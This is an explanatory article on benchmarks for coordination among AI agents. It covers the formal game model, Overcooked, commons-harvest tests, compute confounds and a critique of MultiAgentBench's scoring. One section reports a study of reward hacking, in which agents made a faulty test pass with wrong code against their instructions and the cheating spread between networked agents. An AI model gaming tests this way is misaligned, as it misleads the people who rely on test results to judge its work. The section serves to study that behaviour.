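# Benchmarks for multi-agent coordination in shared, changing environments

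## What does it mean for agents to coordinate in a shared, changing environment?

A multi-agent coordination benchmark is a test that puts several AI agents into one environment, where each agent's actions change what the others can do later. The environment may be a video game, a simulated kitchen, a code repository or a business with a shared budget. Around 2019 researchers built such tests for agents that learned a single game from scratch. Since 2023 they have increasingly tested language models this way.

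### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model by itself turns one text into another. It becomes an agent when software called a harness runs it in a loop. The model receives a description of the situation and produces an action, then the harness carries out the action and includes the result in the model's next input. The harness supplies the model's observations, memory and tools and, where there are several agents, the channel for messages between them.

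*MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with a harness, and the harness can greatly affect its performance. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four interchangeable harnesses on 63 hard command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the OpenHands harness, but they solved 19 and 38 respectively in the PI harness. An agent benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a team's score measures several such pairs plus the channel that connects them.

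A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets people compare agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A program called a verifier can check this by comparing the final state with fixed success conditions. For less clear-cut questions, such as whether two agents planned well together, designers often use a language model, called a model judge, to rate the work or the conversation.

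### The formal model

The usual mathematical description of several agents in one world is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it as

G = (N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀).

N is the set of agents and S the set of states the environment can be in. Aᵢ holds the actions open to agent i, and Oᵢ the observations it can receive. The starting state comes from the probability distribution b₀, and then every step runs the same way:

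1. Each agent i picks an action aᵢ. Together these form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
2. The environment moves from state s to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).
3. Each agent i receives its own observation oᵢ. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability of the whole set o = (o₁, …, oₙ).
4. Each agent i collects a reward Rᵢ(s, a). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

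This is a multi-agent problem because the next state given by T depends on a, the actions of all the agents, so no agent alone controls the consequences of its own action. An agent's behaviour is its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the probability of each action given hᵢ, the agent's own history of observations and actions. A language-model agent works from whatever part of hᵢ its harness has kept in the model's input, so a harness that discards old messages leaves the agent with less information than the environment provided. Messages need no extra symbol, because sending one is an action and the message appears in another agent's observation.

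If all agents have the same reward function, R₁ = … = Rₙ = R, the game is fully cooperative and is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Because the agents share one reward, the joint policy with the highest expected total reward is best for all of them. When rewards differ, there is generally no joint policy that is best for every agent, only equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

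A lone agent that cannot see the whole world can at least keep a running estimate of what state the world is in. With a second agent present that estimate no longer suffices, because what agent j does next depends on hⱼ, which agent i has never seen. Garrido-Merchán shows the effect with two rescuers. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. If both enter the victim's door they score 10, if both enter the empty one they score −10, and if they split up they score a penalty p. Suppose both follow their signals. They are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04, and split with probability 0.32, so the expected score is

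10 × 0.64 − 10 × 0.04 + 0.32p = 6 + 0.32p.

With p = −2 this comes to 5.36, and no other pair of rules does better. With p = −20 it is −0.4, so the rescuers should ignore their signals, though these are just as accurate as before, and always enter the same door, for an expected score of 0. A team that ignores its observations may therefore be playing optimally, and readers of a benchmark result need to know the penalty for failing to coordinate before they call such behaviour a failure.

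### Two cooks and a counter

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that illustrates the remaining terms. Two cooks on a grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served gives both players 20 points. In the layout named Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. Suppose cook A can reach the onions and the dishes, cook B can reach the pot and the serving area, and they can pass items to each other only over a counter.

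The shared state is everything in this kitchen that either cook can change and that affects what happens next: where the cooks stand, what they hold, what lies on the counter, and how full the pot is. When B reaches for the counter, B picks up an onion if A has left one there and nothing otherwise, so the result of the same action depends on what A did earlier.

Partial observability means that each agent sees only part of the state. The original game lacks it, since each cook observes the whole layout, as *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes. In a later version, Overcooked v2, each cook sees only a square around its position with sides of 2R + 1 tiles, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). With R = 1, the square contains nine tiles, and B at the pot may not know whether an onion is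 waiting.

Feedback in the kitchen is delayed. A earns nothing for putting down its first onion. The points come only after two more onions are added, the soup cooks, and a cook puts it in a dish and delivers it. If the points come late, the reward does not show which of several dozen earlier moves caused the delay. The horizon is the number of steps in a test, which was 400 in the experiments of Carroll and colleagues. If the tests had stopped after 20 steps, the best team would have had the same score as the worst, zero, because the soup alone takes that long to cook.

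Coupling is how strongly one agent's results depend on what the others do. In Forced Coordination it is extreme: if A stands still, B serves nothing, however skilled B is. In another layout, Cramped Room, both cooks share one small space and the main difficulty is that they bump into each other. A shared reward does not create coupling. Two cooks in two complete, separate kitchens could have their soups added into one score, which would make the game cooperative on paper while leaving neither cook any reason to think about the other. (How much time passes between one agent's action and another's that depends on it is a further property, and it can vary independently.)

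Some changes in the kitchen are not caused by either cook. If both cooks wait, the soup still cooks. Any change that T still produces when every agent does nothing comes from the environment. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses a kitchen where orders keep arriving, each with a strict deadline, and failed deliveries lose points. A new order can make a sensible division of labour wrong halfway through, even though neither cook has made a mistake. A single agent could also have to adapt to new orders. Only the changes that agents cause for one another make the problem one of coordination, so a benchmark where most changes come from the environment may be testing how well each agent adapts by itself.

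### Coordination as managing dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, a 1994 survey by Malone and Crowston that drew on economics, computer science and organisation theory, defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". This definition fits these cases best. It implies, as Malone and Crowston point out, that activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination.

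They also sorted dependencies into types, and the kitchen has nearly all of them. The counter and the floor are shared resources, which people manage by rules such as first come, first served. A and B stand in a producer/consumer relation, so the onion must be on the counter before B can use it, it must get from one cook to the other, and it must be what B needs. The third condition can fail in one layout in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, and a pair that fails to agree on one may produce a mixture that earns nothing. The kitchen also has simultaneity constraints, since two cooks cannot fit through the same gap at once, and the whole job has to be split into parts.

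On this view, coordination is a behavior of agents, but most benchmarks measure the team's results. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged this by calling total reward a proxy for coordination ability. Two cooks can score badly because they hand things over badly or because one of them walks into walls. Walking into walls shows poor base-task skill, which is what an agent can do in the environment without depending on the others. Two comparisons help separate coordination from base-task skill. A solo baseline is the score of one agent given the whole task, and a communication ablation repeats the team's test with messages between agents switched off.

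The definition doesn't require agents to share a goal, and Malone and Crowston counted competition as a way of managing dependencies. In the formal model, cooperative and competitive games differ only in their reward functions. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) gives cooperative agents identical rewards, defines two-player zero-sum games by R₁ = −R₂, and places no restriction on rewards in general-sum games. Many general-sum games have mixed goals, meaning that the agents' interests partly overlap. In an example from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), players harvest apples that grow back unless somebody takes the last one in a patch. Each player gains by picking, but all of them lose if nobody holds back.

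Another agent's mistake can help an agent when the two compete and hurt it when they cooperate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative tree, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 and gets 1 when the partner errs. Agents with identical goals can also fail to coordinate even when each has learned to play well. Suppose two agents must each send a 0 or a 1 and score a point if they match. One pair may settle on always sending 0 and another on always sending 1, so both pairs score every time. Garrido-Merchán notes that an agent from one pair scores nothing when it plays with an agent from the other.

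### Test environments before language models

Today's benchmarks descend from environments for multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) took combat from the strategy game StarCraft II and gave every soldier on one side its own agent. The agents fought the game's scripted opponent in 14 scenarios and were scored on the share of battles they won. They could see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, and could not tell a teammate out of sight from a dead one. They had to concentrate their fire without firing more shots at an enemy than were needed to kill it. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Hints draw on a supply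 of eight tokens, so players must also infer meaning from which hint a partner chose to give. A perfect game scores 25. The learning agents of the time did reasonably well with partners they had trained with but were unreliable with new ones.

Overcooked gave a similar result later in 2019. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse when paired with a model of human play. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot to test for this weakness. One agent's behaviour is part of another's environment, so they could make new tests by swapping in unfamiliar co-players, and they produced more than 80 scenarios with cooperative, competitive and mixed goals. Researchers disagree about whether the older environments required coordination. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) argue that several of them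 needed little reasoning about partners. Researchers began testing language models in these environments in 2023, when *LLM-Coordination* placed them in Overcooked with a written description of the rules and kitchen layout. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) surveyed the environments built for language-model agents and judged them poorly suited to settings with more than one agent.

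## Why do short tests with loosely connected agents miss coordination effects?

A benchmark can put several agents in one environment and still measure only how well each performs alone. Whether it also measures coordination depends mostly on how strongly the agents affect one another, how long the test runs, and how much computing power each side of a comparison gets.

### When a team's score is only a sum

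Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe a case in which a team problem falls apart into separate single-agent problems. Suppose the state has one part for each agent, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), and the following hold:

- Each agent's part changes only through its own actions: T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(s′₁ | s₁, a₁) × … × Tₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ).
- Each agent's observation depends only on its own part and its own action, so Z splits into a product in the same way.
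- The team's reward is the sum of individual rewards: R(s, a) = R₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Rₙ(sₙ, aₙ).

(They also assume that the agents' observations together reveal the whole state. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) gives the product formula for n agents.)

Write Vᵢ(πᵢ) for the total reward that agent i can expect under its policy πᵢ. Nothing another agent does enters Vᵢ, so the team's expected score is V₁(π₁) + … + Vₙ(πₙ), and

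max [V₁(π₁) + … + Vₙ(πₙ)] = max V₁(π₁) + … + max Vₙ(πₙ).

The team therefore does best when each agent does its own task as well as it can. If the cooks in the two separate kitchens serve 5 and 7 soups, the team scores 12, and replacing the weaker cook with one who serves 6 adds one soup, whoever the partner is. Messages can't help, because neither cook knows anything the other could use. A benchmark built like this ranks teams by how well their members do the base task, even if the result is called a coordination score.

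Breaking any one of these conditions connects the agents. Goldman and Zilberstein give examples with robots on a grid. If two robots push the same obstacle from opposite sides, where each ends up depends on the other, so their transitions can no longer be modeled separately. If the robots carry flashlights, what one can see depends on whether the other has switched its light on. Rewards alone can also connect agents. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes problems in which Mars rovers collect samples without affecting each other's movements or observations, but the reward changes once both have done certain things. Suppose two samples are worth 5 points each alone and 15 as a pair. A rover deciding whether to make a trip that subtracts 7 points then needs to know what the other rover will do.

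Most environments lie somewhere between full independence and tight coupling. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, worked out exactly when the sum still holds for a given team policy, assuming that rewards add up. For two agents A and B, the team's value splits into one term per agent, for every such reward, if and only if the transition matrix P has the form

P = x₁ P_A⁽¹⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽¹⁾ + … + x_K P_A⁽ᴷ⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽ᴷ⁾,

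where the weights x₁, …, x_K add up to 1 and ⊗ joins two independent processes into one. A power cut that stops the stoves in both of the separate kitchens fits this form. The cooks have their bad luck at the same moment, but neither affects the other and their scores still add up.

For systems that don't fit the form, Chen and Peng measure the distance to the nearest system that does, which bounds the error from adding up individual values. For a common family of rules, which serve agents in order of a priority score, this error grows no faster than the square root of the number of agents. If the total reward grows in proportion to the number of agents, the share of the score that comes from their interaction shrinks as agents are added. A benchmark with a thousand weakly connected agents may therefore test coordination less well than one with two cooks sharing a counter.

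### Greed and restraint in a shared lake

Even with tightly coupled agents, a test can end before the coupling matters. Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. After each round's harvest, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. (Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used these numbers in a benchmark where several weaker models of the time emptied the lake in the first month.)

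If every agent takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one round and each agent finishes with 20, however long the test runs. If every agent takes 10 tons per round, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so each agent has 10T tons after T rounds. Taking 20 tons therefore yields more in a one-round test, the two strategies tie at two rounds, and taking 10 yields more from the third round on. After twelve rounds, agents that take 10 tons per round have 120 tons each.

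A single greedy agent among four restrained ones is harder to detect. In the first round, the group takes 60 tons, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. In the second round, it takes 60 again, and the remaining 20 grow to 40. In the third round, the agents want 60 tons, but only 40 are left. If they divide these in proportion to what each asked for, the greedy agent gets 13.3 tons, each of the others gets 6.7, and the lake is empty.

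| Rounds | All take 20 | All take 10 | One takes 20: its total | One takes 20: each other agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| 12 | 20 | 120 | 53.3 | 26.7 |

A group in which every agent is greedy looks bad from the third round, but until the sixth, a lone greedy agent does better than it would have by restraining itself. A five-round test would therefore show that greed harms the group but miss that it eventually leaves the lone agent worse off.

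Restraint also doesn't help an agent if the others don't hold back. If four agents ask for 20 tons and one asks for 10, the lake is empty after two rounds and the restrained agent has about 12 tons, less than the 20 it would have had if it had also asked for 20. An agent that takes 20 tons in a long test may be short-sighted or may have correctly predicted what the others will do.

The result also depends on whether the agents know when the test ends. If they do, each can take 10 tons a round for eleven rounds and 20 in the last, for a total of 130. Emptying the lake is the best move in round twelve, though it would be a mistake in round one, so a designer who wants to test whether agents can sustain a resource has a reason to hide the end date.

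### Which agent caused a late result?

Feedback in the lake arrives late, as a single loss to which five agents contributed. Working out how much each decision by each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem. A common approach is to change one agent's behaviour, hold the others fixed and compare the results.

In the lake, this approach misses most of the damage. Five greedy agents take 100 tons in total. If one of them had asked for only 10 tons per round, the group would have taken 90 tons in the first round and 20 in the second, after regrowth, for a total of 110. By this measure, each agent's greed reduces the group's total by 10 tons, which adds up to 50 for all five. But a restrained group takes 600 tons over twelve rounds, so the real loss is 500 tons, most of which no single agent could have prevented.

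In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how researchers train teams of language-model agents, Zhang (2026) explains that long tasks make the problem worse. If a team gets one reward at the end and every decision receives an equal share of the credit, each decision's signal becomes harder to tell from noise as the number of decisions grows. A message that points out a fatal flaw in a plan can rescue a run of 1,500 steps, but it gets the same credit as a routine message. When an agent launches a helper and the run succeeds, nobody has seen whether it would have succeeded without the helper.

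Zhang is concerned with training, but language-model agents that adapt during a test have a similar problem. They must infer from a poor catch in round three what somebody did in round one, which a one-round test never requires. Zhang recommends reporting results separately for tasks of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, since a method that works at 50 steps may fail at 500. The AI company Moonshot had reported runs of up to 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 agents, but Zhang found no open benchmark of that length as of May 2026.

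### More agents also means more computation

Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time. If ten copies work on it independently and a verifier picks out any correct answer, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, without any coordination. Zhang argues that benchmarks scored only on final success therefore reward computation, because a method that launches more agents in parallel looks the same as one that divides the work better.

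Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran experiments that separate the effect of sharing from the effect of making more attempts. Their agents ran Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. Each agent had its own copy of the environment, and only the best verified submission counted. On a graph node classification task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points out of 100, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten agents that shared a forum averaged 79.0. Of the team's 26.9-point lead over the single agent, 17.0 points came from having ten attempts and 9.9 from sharing. A benchmark that compared only the team and the single agent would therefore overstate the effect of sharing by a factor of 2.7.

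Sharing still had a real effect on eight of the 12 tasks. Comparisons at equal computation can also reveal harm from organising a team badly. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than the same number of independent agents on three tasks.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's advantage over a single agent into two parts:

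p_team − p_single = (p_team − f) + (f − p_single).

Here p stands for accuracy, and f is the best accuracy that agents could reach without communicating, using the same computation budget as the team. The first bracket is the effect of coordination and the second is the effect of extra computation. Nobody knows f exactly, but any baseline without communication that uses no more computation than the team sets a lower bound on f. If the team fails to beat such a baseline, its coordination effect is zero or negative. In one set of debate experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, a single run was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents 71.5%, but a majority vote over five separate answers, which needed no communication, was right 74.7% of the time. Across nine published studies, multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, and in 53 of these the advantage disappeared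 against a baseline that sampled several answers.

Other results are mostly similar. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens, the units of text in which a model reasons, and found that the single agents did as well or better. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team with the same number of model calls as a single agent led by 1.5 percentage points, well within noise, and the team only tied when it used two to three times the computation. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance in Anthropic's internal tests of its multi-agent research system.

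But *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for one design, mixture-of-agents, in which models build on each other's answers in layers. On the question set MMLU-Pro, this design was more accurate than voting over one model's answers with the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested mixture-of-agents on the same question set with a single open model and found no such advantage. The positive result came from combining different models, which may explain part of the disagreement. If so, both the variety of models and the communication between them contributed to the gain.

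Many of these comparisons use questions with fixed answers, where parallel attempts don't interfere with each other. This makes extra attempts so effective that the confound affects loosely coupled tests most. Agents sharing a lake can't each try a different harvest and keep the best result. If ten agents instead of five took 10 tons each, they would empty the lake in the first round.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

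The clearest recent evidence that groups behave in ways solo tests don't predict comes from experiments on cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

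One of these experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at that point.

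The setup is close to the separable case. Every agent had a private copy of the task, and whether its code passed depended on that code alone. The agents were connected only through what they observed, but this still changed their behavior. A solo test would have missed the effect, and a one-round test would have caught about a third of it.

The contrast between 44% and 2% doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, because only the planted cheater was assigned at random. Vaid's smaller experiments do prove it. With GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to a record of teammates' work raised cheating from 9% to 86%. The experiments also show how easily other causes can look like a group effect. In an early experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the gap to a sentence in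 the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and didn't receive it.

The effect also has limits. All the agents in the networks ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In the experiment that included Claude Opus 5.5, that model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Copying a neighbour's code also isn't coordination in Malone and Crowston's sense, since the agents had no dependencies to manage. The study shows only that how an agent behaves alone can be a poor guide to how it behaves among others.

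### What short tests do well

One advantage of short tests is that they can be repeated more often. A budget of 4,000 steps allows 400 runs of ten steps or 20 runs of 200. If a team succeeds about half the time, the margin of error on its success rate is roughly 5 percentage points with 400 runs and 22 with 20. Wang and colleagues faced this limit because a single run of a ten-agent team took 120 agent-hours, and they had only 10 or 11 such runs per task. An important effect can occur in a long test and still go undetected because the test takes too many resources to repeat often enough.

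Short tests are also easier to interpret. By changing one entry in a record and counting what happened next, Vaid could show that one accepted cheat changes what agents do. The same question is much harder to answer in the networks, where agents influence one another for five rounds. The short experiments identified a cause, and the longer ones showed how far it spread.

A short test can also be tightly coupled. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench* (2026), which lasts at most 30 steps, agents who share forks at a table can block one another completely on the first move. A long test may involve no coupling. If each of the five fishers had a private pond holding 20 tons, which doubled after every harvest up to 20, taking everything at once would again beat taking 10 tons a round in a one-round test, tie at two rounds and lose by 20 to 120 after twelve. But each fisher could secure the 120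 tons alone, so the longer test would measure patience, whereas the same twelve rounds on a shared lake would test coordination.

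## What does MultiAgentBench measure?

Many tests of agent teams score only what the team achieved. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2025) designed *MultiAgentBench* to score the teamwork as well. They released it in March 2025 with MARBLE, the software that runs it, and researchers were still using it in 2026. Its coordination measures depend heavily on other things, such as team size and how much the agents talk.

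### Six scenarios in one framework

MARBLE represents a team as a graph. Each connection has a label, such as "supervises" or "negotiates", and agents can talk only to those they are connected to. Planners divide the task and assign the parts, and actors carry them out by calling tools. The connections can take four forms:

- In a star, one planner assigns all the work and collects the results.
- In a tree, a top planner delegates to lower planners, who direct the actors.
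- In a chain, each agent passes its decision to the next.
- In a graph, actors talk to one another directly and plan at the same time. The main experiments used this form.

| Scenario | Task | What the agents share | What an agent can't see | Basis of the task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal, starting from a paper's introduction | The discussion and the draft | Little | A model judge's ratings of innovation, safety and feasibility |
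| Minecraft | Build a structure from a complete description | The blocks in place and a chest of supplies | Anything outside its scanning range | Share of blocks with the right type, position and orientation |
| Database | Find out why a database is slow | A running database, which the agents mostly just read | The cause, and teammates' findings until they report them | Share of cases in which one of two guesses is right |
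| Coding | Write a program to a specification | The code | Little | Ratings of instruction-following, executability, consistency and quality |
| Bargaining | Two buyers and two sellers negotiate over a product | The offers so far | The other side's intentions | A model judge's ratings of strategy, progress and interaction |
| Werewolf | Villagers try to find the werewolves among them | Who is alive, who is sheriff, which potions are left | Other players' roles and night-time actions | Average of one-day goal completion and full-game win rate |

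Coupling varies a lot between these scenarios. In Minecraft, a misplaced block obstructs every agent, and in coding, one agent's revision changes what the next agent tests. The database scenario is nearly separable. The planner gives each of five agents one of five possible causes to check, and nothing one agent reads changes what the others will find, so a single agent could check all five in turn.

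MultiAgentBench runs are short, with at most 5 iterations for research tasks and 20 for Minecraft, although the appendix also mentions stopping Minecraft runs after the tenth turn. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) groups MultiAgentBench with collaboration tests that typically have shorter horizons.

The delayed effects of agents' actions are clearest in Werewolf. In one game, villagers running on Llama-3.3-70B elected a sheriff on the first day. The sheriff's badge adds half a vote, and it passed to two other villagers as its holders died. On the fourth day, it let the last villager outvote the last werewolf by 1.5 to 1. In another game, a GPT-4o agent played the Seer, who can check one player's identity each night. It found a werewolf on the first night and told nobody. The Witch had an antidote but didn't use it when the werewolves attacked the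 Seer, and the villagers lost.

This scenario also shows that a short test can miss large differences between models. Zhu and colleagues started from saved games and ran either a single day and night or the whole rest of the game, with GPT-4o playing the werewolves. Over one day, Llama-3.3-70B completed 38% of goals such as protecting the Seer or voting out a werewolf, and Llama-3.1-70B completed 36%. In full games, they won 35% and 3%. The choice of measure also mattered, since a one-day points tally that subtracted the werewolves' gains did separate the two models, at 0.28 and −1.07.

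### A milestone score that shrinks as teams grow

While the agents work, a language model checks whether they have reached a milestone, such as a first complete proposal, and lists the agents that contributed. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of the M milestones, its individual score is nⱼ/M. The team's key performance indicator (KPI) is the average over its N agents:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M).

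Suppose three agents reach all six milestones of a task, and the detector credits them with 4, 2 and 1 contributions. The KPI is 7/(3 × 6), or about 0.39, even though the team reached every milestone.

To see why, suppose a team reaches R of its M milestones and the detector credits k agents, on average, for each one reached. The contributions then add up to R × k, so

KPI = (R/M) × (k/N).

The first factor is the team's progress. The second is the share of the team that gets credit for a typical milestone, which has little to do with how well the agents work together. Dividing up the work to avoid duplicated effort lowers this share, even though that is one of the main purposes of coordination. If each milestone has exactly one contributor, a team of N agents that completes every milestone scores 1/N, which is 0.33 for three agents and 0.14 for seven. If three agents complete every milestone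 and all work on each one, they score 1.00.

In the research scenario, the detector's instructions make this worse by limiting its list to the top two or three contributors. As a result, k can't exceed 3, and the highest possible KPI is 0.60 for five agents and 0.43 for seven.

Zhu and colleagues tested teams of 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents on 20 research tasks and found that the KPI fell as teams grew, which they attributed to the greater complexity of collaboration. But because of how the KPI is defined, part of the fall would appear even if the larger teams coordinated perfectly. If the detector credits three agents for each milestone, a team that grows from three to seven must reach 2.3 times as many milestones to keep the same KPI. Readers can't work out from the KPI alone how much of the fall is due to worse teamwork, so reporting R/M separately would have helped.

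### Ratings of messages and plans

A model judge rates the team's communication and planning on separate scales from 1 to 5. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 in the results. The communication rating covers clarity, good use of results, and whether messages fit the agents' roles and relationships. The planning rating covers clear assignments, defined roles and a sensible distribution of work.

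If agents don't communicate, the communication half of the score is zero. A team that coordinates silently, such as two cooks passing onions across a counter without a word, can therefore score at most 50 out of 100, even if it plans well and manages its dependencies perfectly. Zhu and colleagues also found that the coordination score rose markedly between one agent and three, but a lone agent has no teammate to talk to, so the scoring rule probably accounts for some of that rise.

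The score also partly reflects the task's outcome if the judge follows its instructions. When rating communication, the judge sees the team's task results and is told to assess whether the messages helped the task progress. When rating planning, it is told to assess whether the plans led to successful progress. *TeamBench* (2026) lists this score among those that can give too much credit to work that fails fixed checks.

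### What the 2025 experiments found

Zhu and colleagues tested five models, all of which have since been overtaken. GPT-4o-mini had the highest task score in four of the six scenarios and the highest average, 52.7, compared with 48.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. This lead depended on Minecraft, where GPT-4o-mini scored 33.6 and no other model reached 10. Across the other five scenarios, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 57.6, slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini's 56.6.

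In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of any model, 75.00, but a task score of only 0.21. Zhu and colleagues traced the low task score to the model's tool calls, fewer than half of which could run, compared with almost all of those from the two GPT models. The judge rated the agents' communication and planning highly, but they could place almost no blocks. This is a failure of base-task skill. It shows one use for a separate coordination score, since the task score alone would have suggested that the agents were bad at coordinating too.

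On the database tasks, random guessing would score 40, because a model gets two guesses among five equally common causes. Two of the five models scored lower, at 28.5 and 34, and the best scored 53.

Zhu and colleagues also compared ways of organising a team in the research scenario. The graph had the best task performance and used the fewest tokens, the star had similar task scores, and the tree did worst. They also compared planning methods for the star. Coordination was best when the planner wrote down what it expected from each step, compared this with what happened and adjusted the next plan. With this method, milestone achievement rose by 3%. Group discussion did worst on every measure, possibly because too many agents were planning. The abstract of the final version, published in July 2025, leaves out the claims about GPT-4o-mini and the graph but keeps the 3% gain.

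Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of iterations on ten Minecraft tasks. The task and coordination scores both rose from 1 to 7 iterations and dropped sharply at 10. At 20, the task score recovered while the coordination score stayed near its level at 10. They suggest that long interactions may bring communication overhead or conflicting instructions. But the task score's recovery at 20 iterations counts against this explanation, and with only ten tasks the dip could easily be noise.

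### Do the coordination scores predict task scores?

Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because, they say, one model had the highest score on both in three scenarios. Their table shows this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. If the two scores were unrelated, there would still be a one-in-five chance that the same model, out of five, led on both in a given scenario, and about a 34% chance that this happened in at least two of six scenarios.

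The full order of the models can be compared with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are exactly reversed. These correlations follow from the published scores:

| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o-mini (84.1) | Llama-3.3-70B (72.0) | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o-mini (33.6) | Llama-3.1-70B (75.0) | −0.5 |
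| Database | Llama-3.1-70B (53.0) | GPT-3.5-turbo (60.9) | −0.1 |
| Coding | GPT-4o-mini (65.1) | GPT-3.5-turbo (76.2) | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o-mini (74.5) | GPT-4o-mini (74.2) | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | Llama-3.3-70B (36.3) | Llama-3.3-70B (76.3) | 0.9 |

In all four scenarios where the agents share a goal, models with higher coordination scores tended to have lower task scores. In coding, the ranking by coordination score is the exact reverse of the ranking by task score. Each of these figures is very uncertain because there are only five models. Still, the table doesn't support the claim, and elsewhere in the paper Zhu and colleagues say that the relationship is complex and that success depends mainly on model ability.

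The coordination score could be valid even if it correlates only weakly with task results. If it measures something other than results, the two should sometimes differ, and skill at the base task could hide a real benefit of coordination. The score would then need other evidence that it measures coordination, and the main candidate is a comparison with human ratings.

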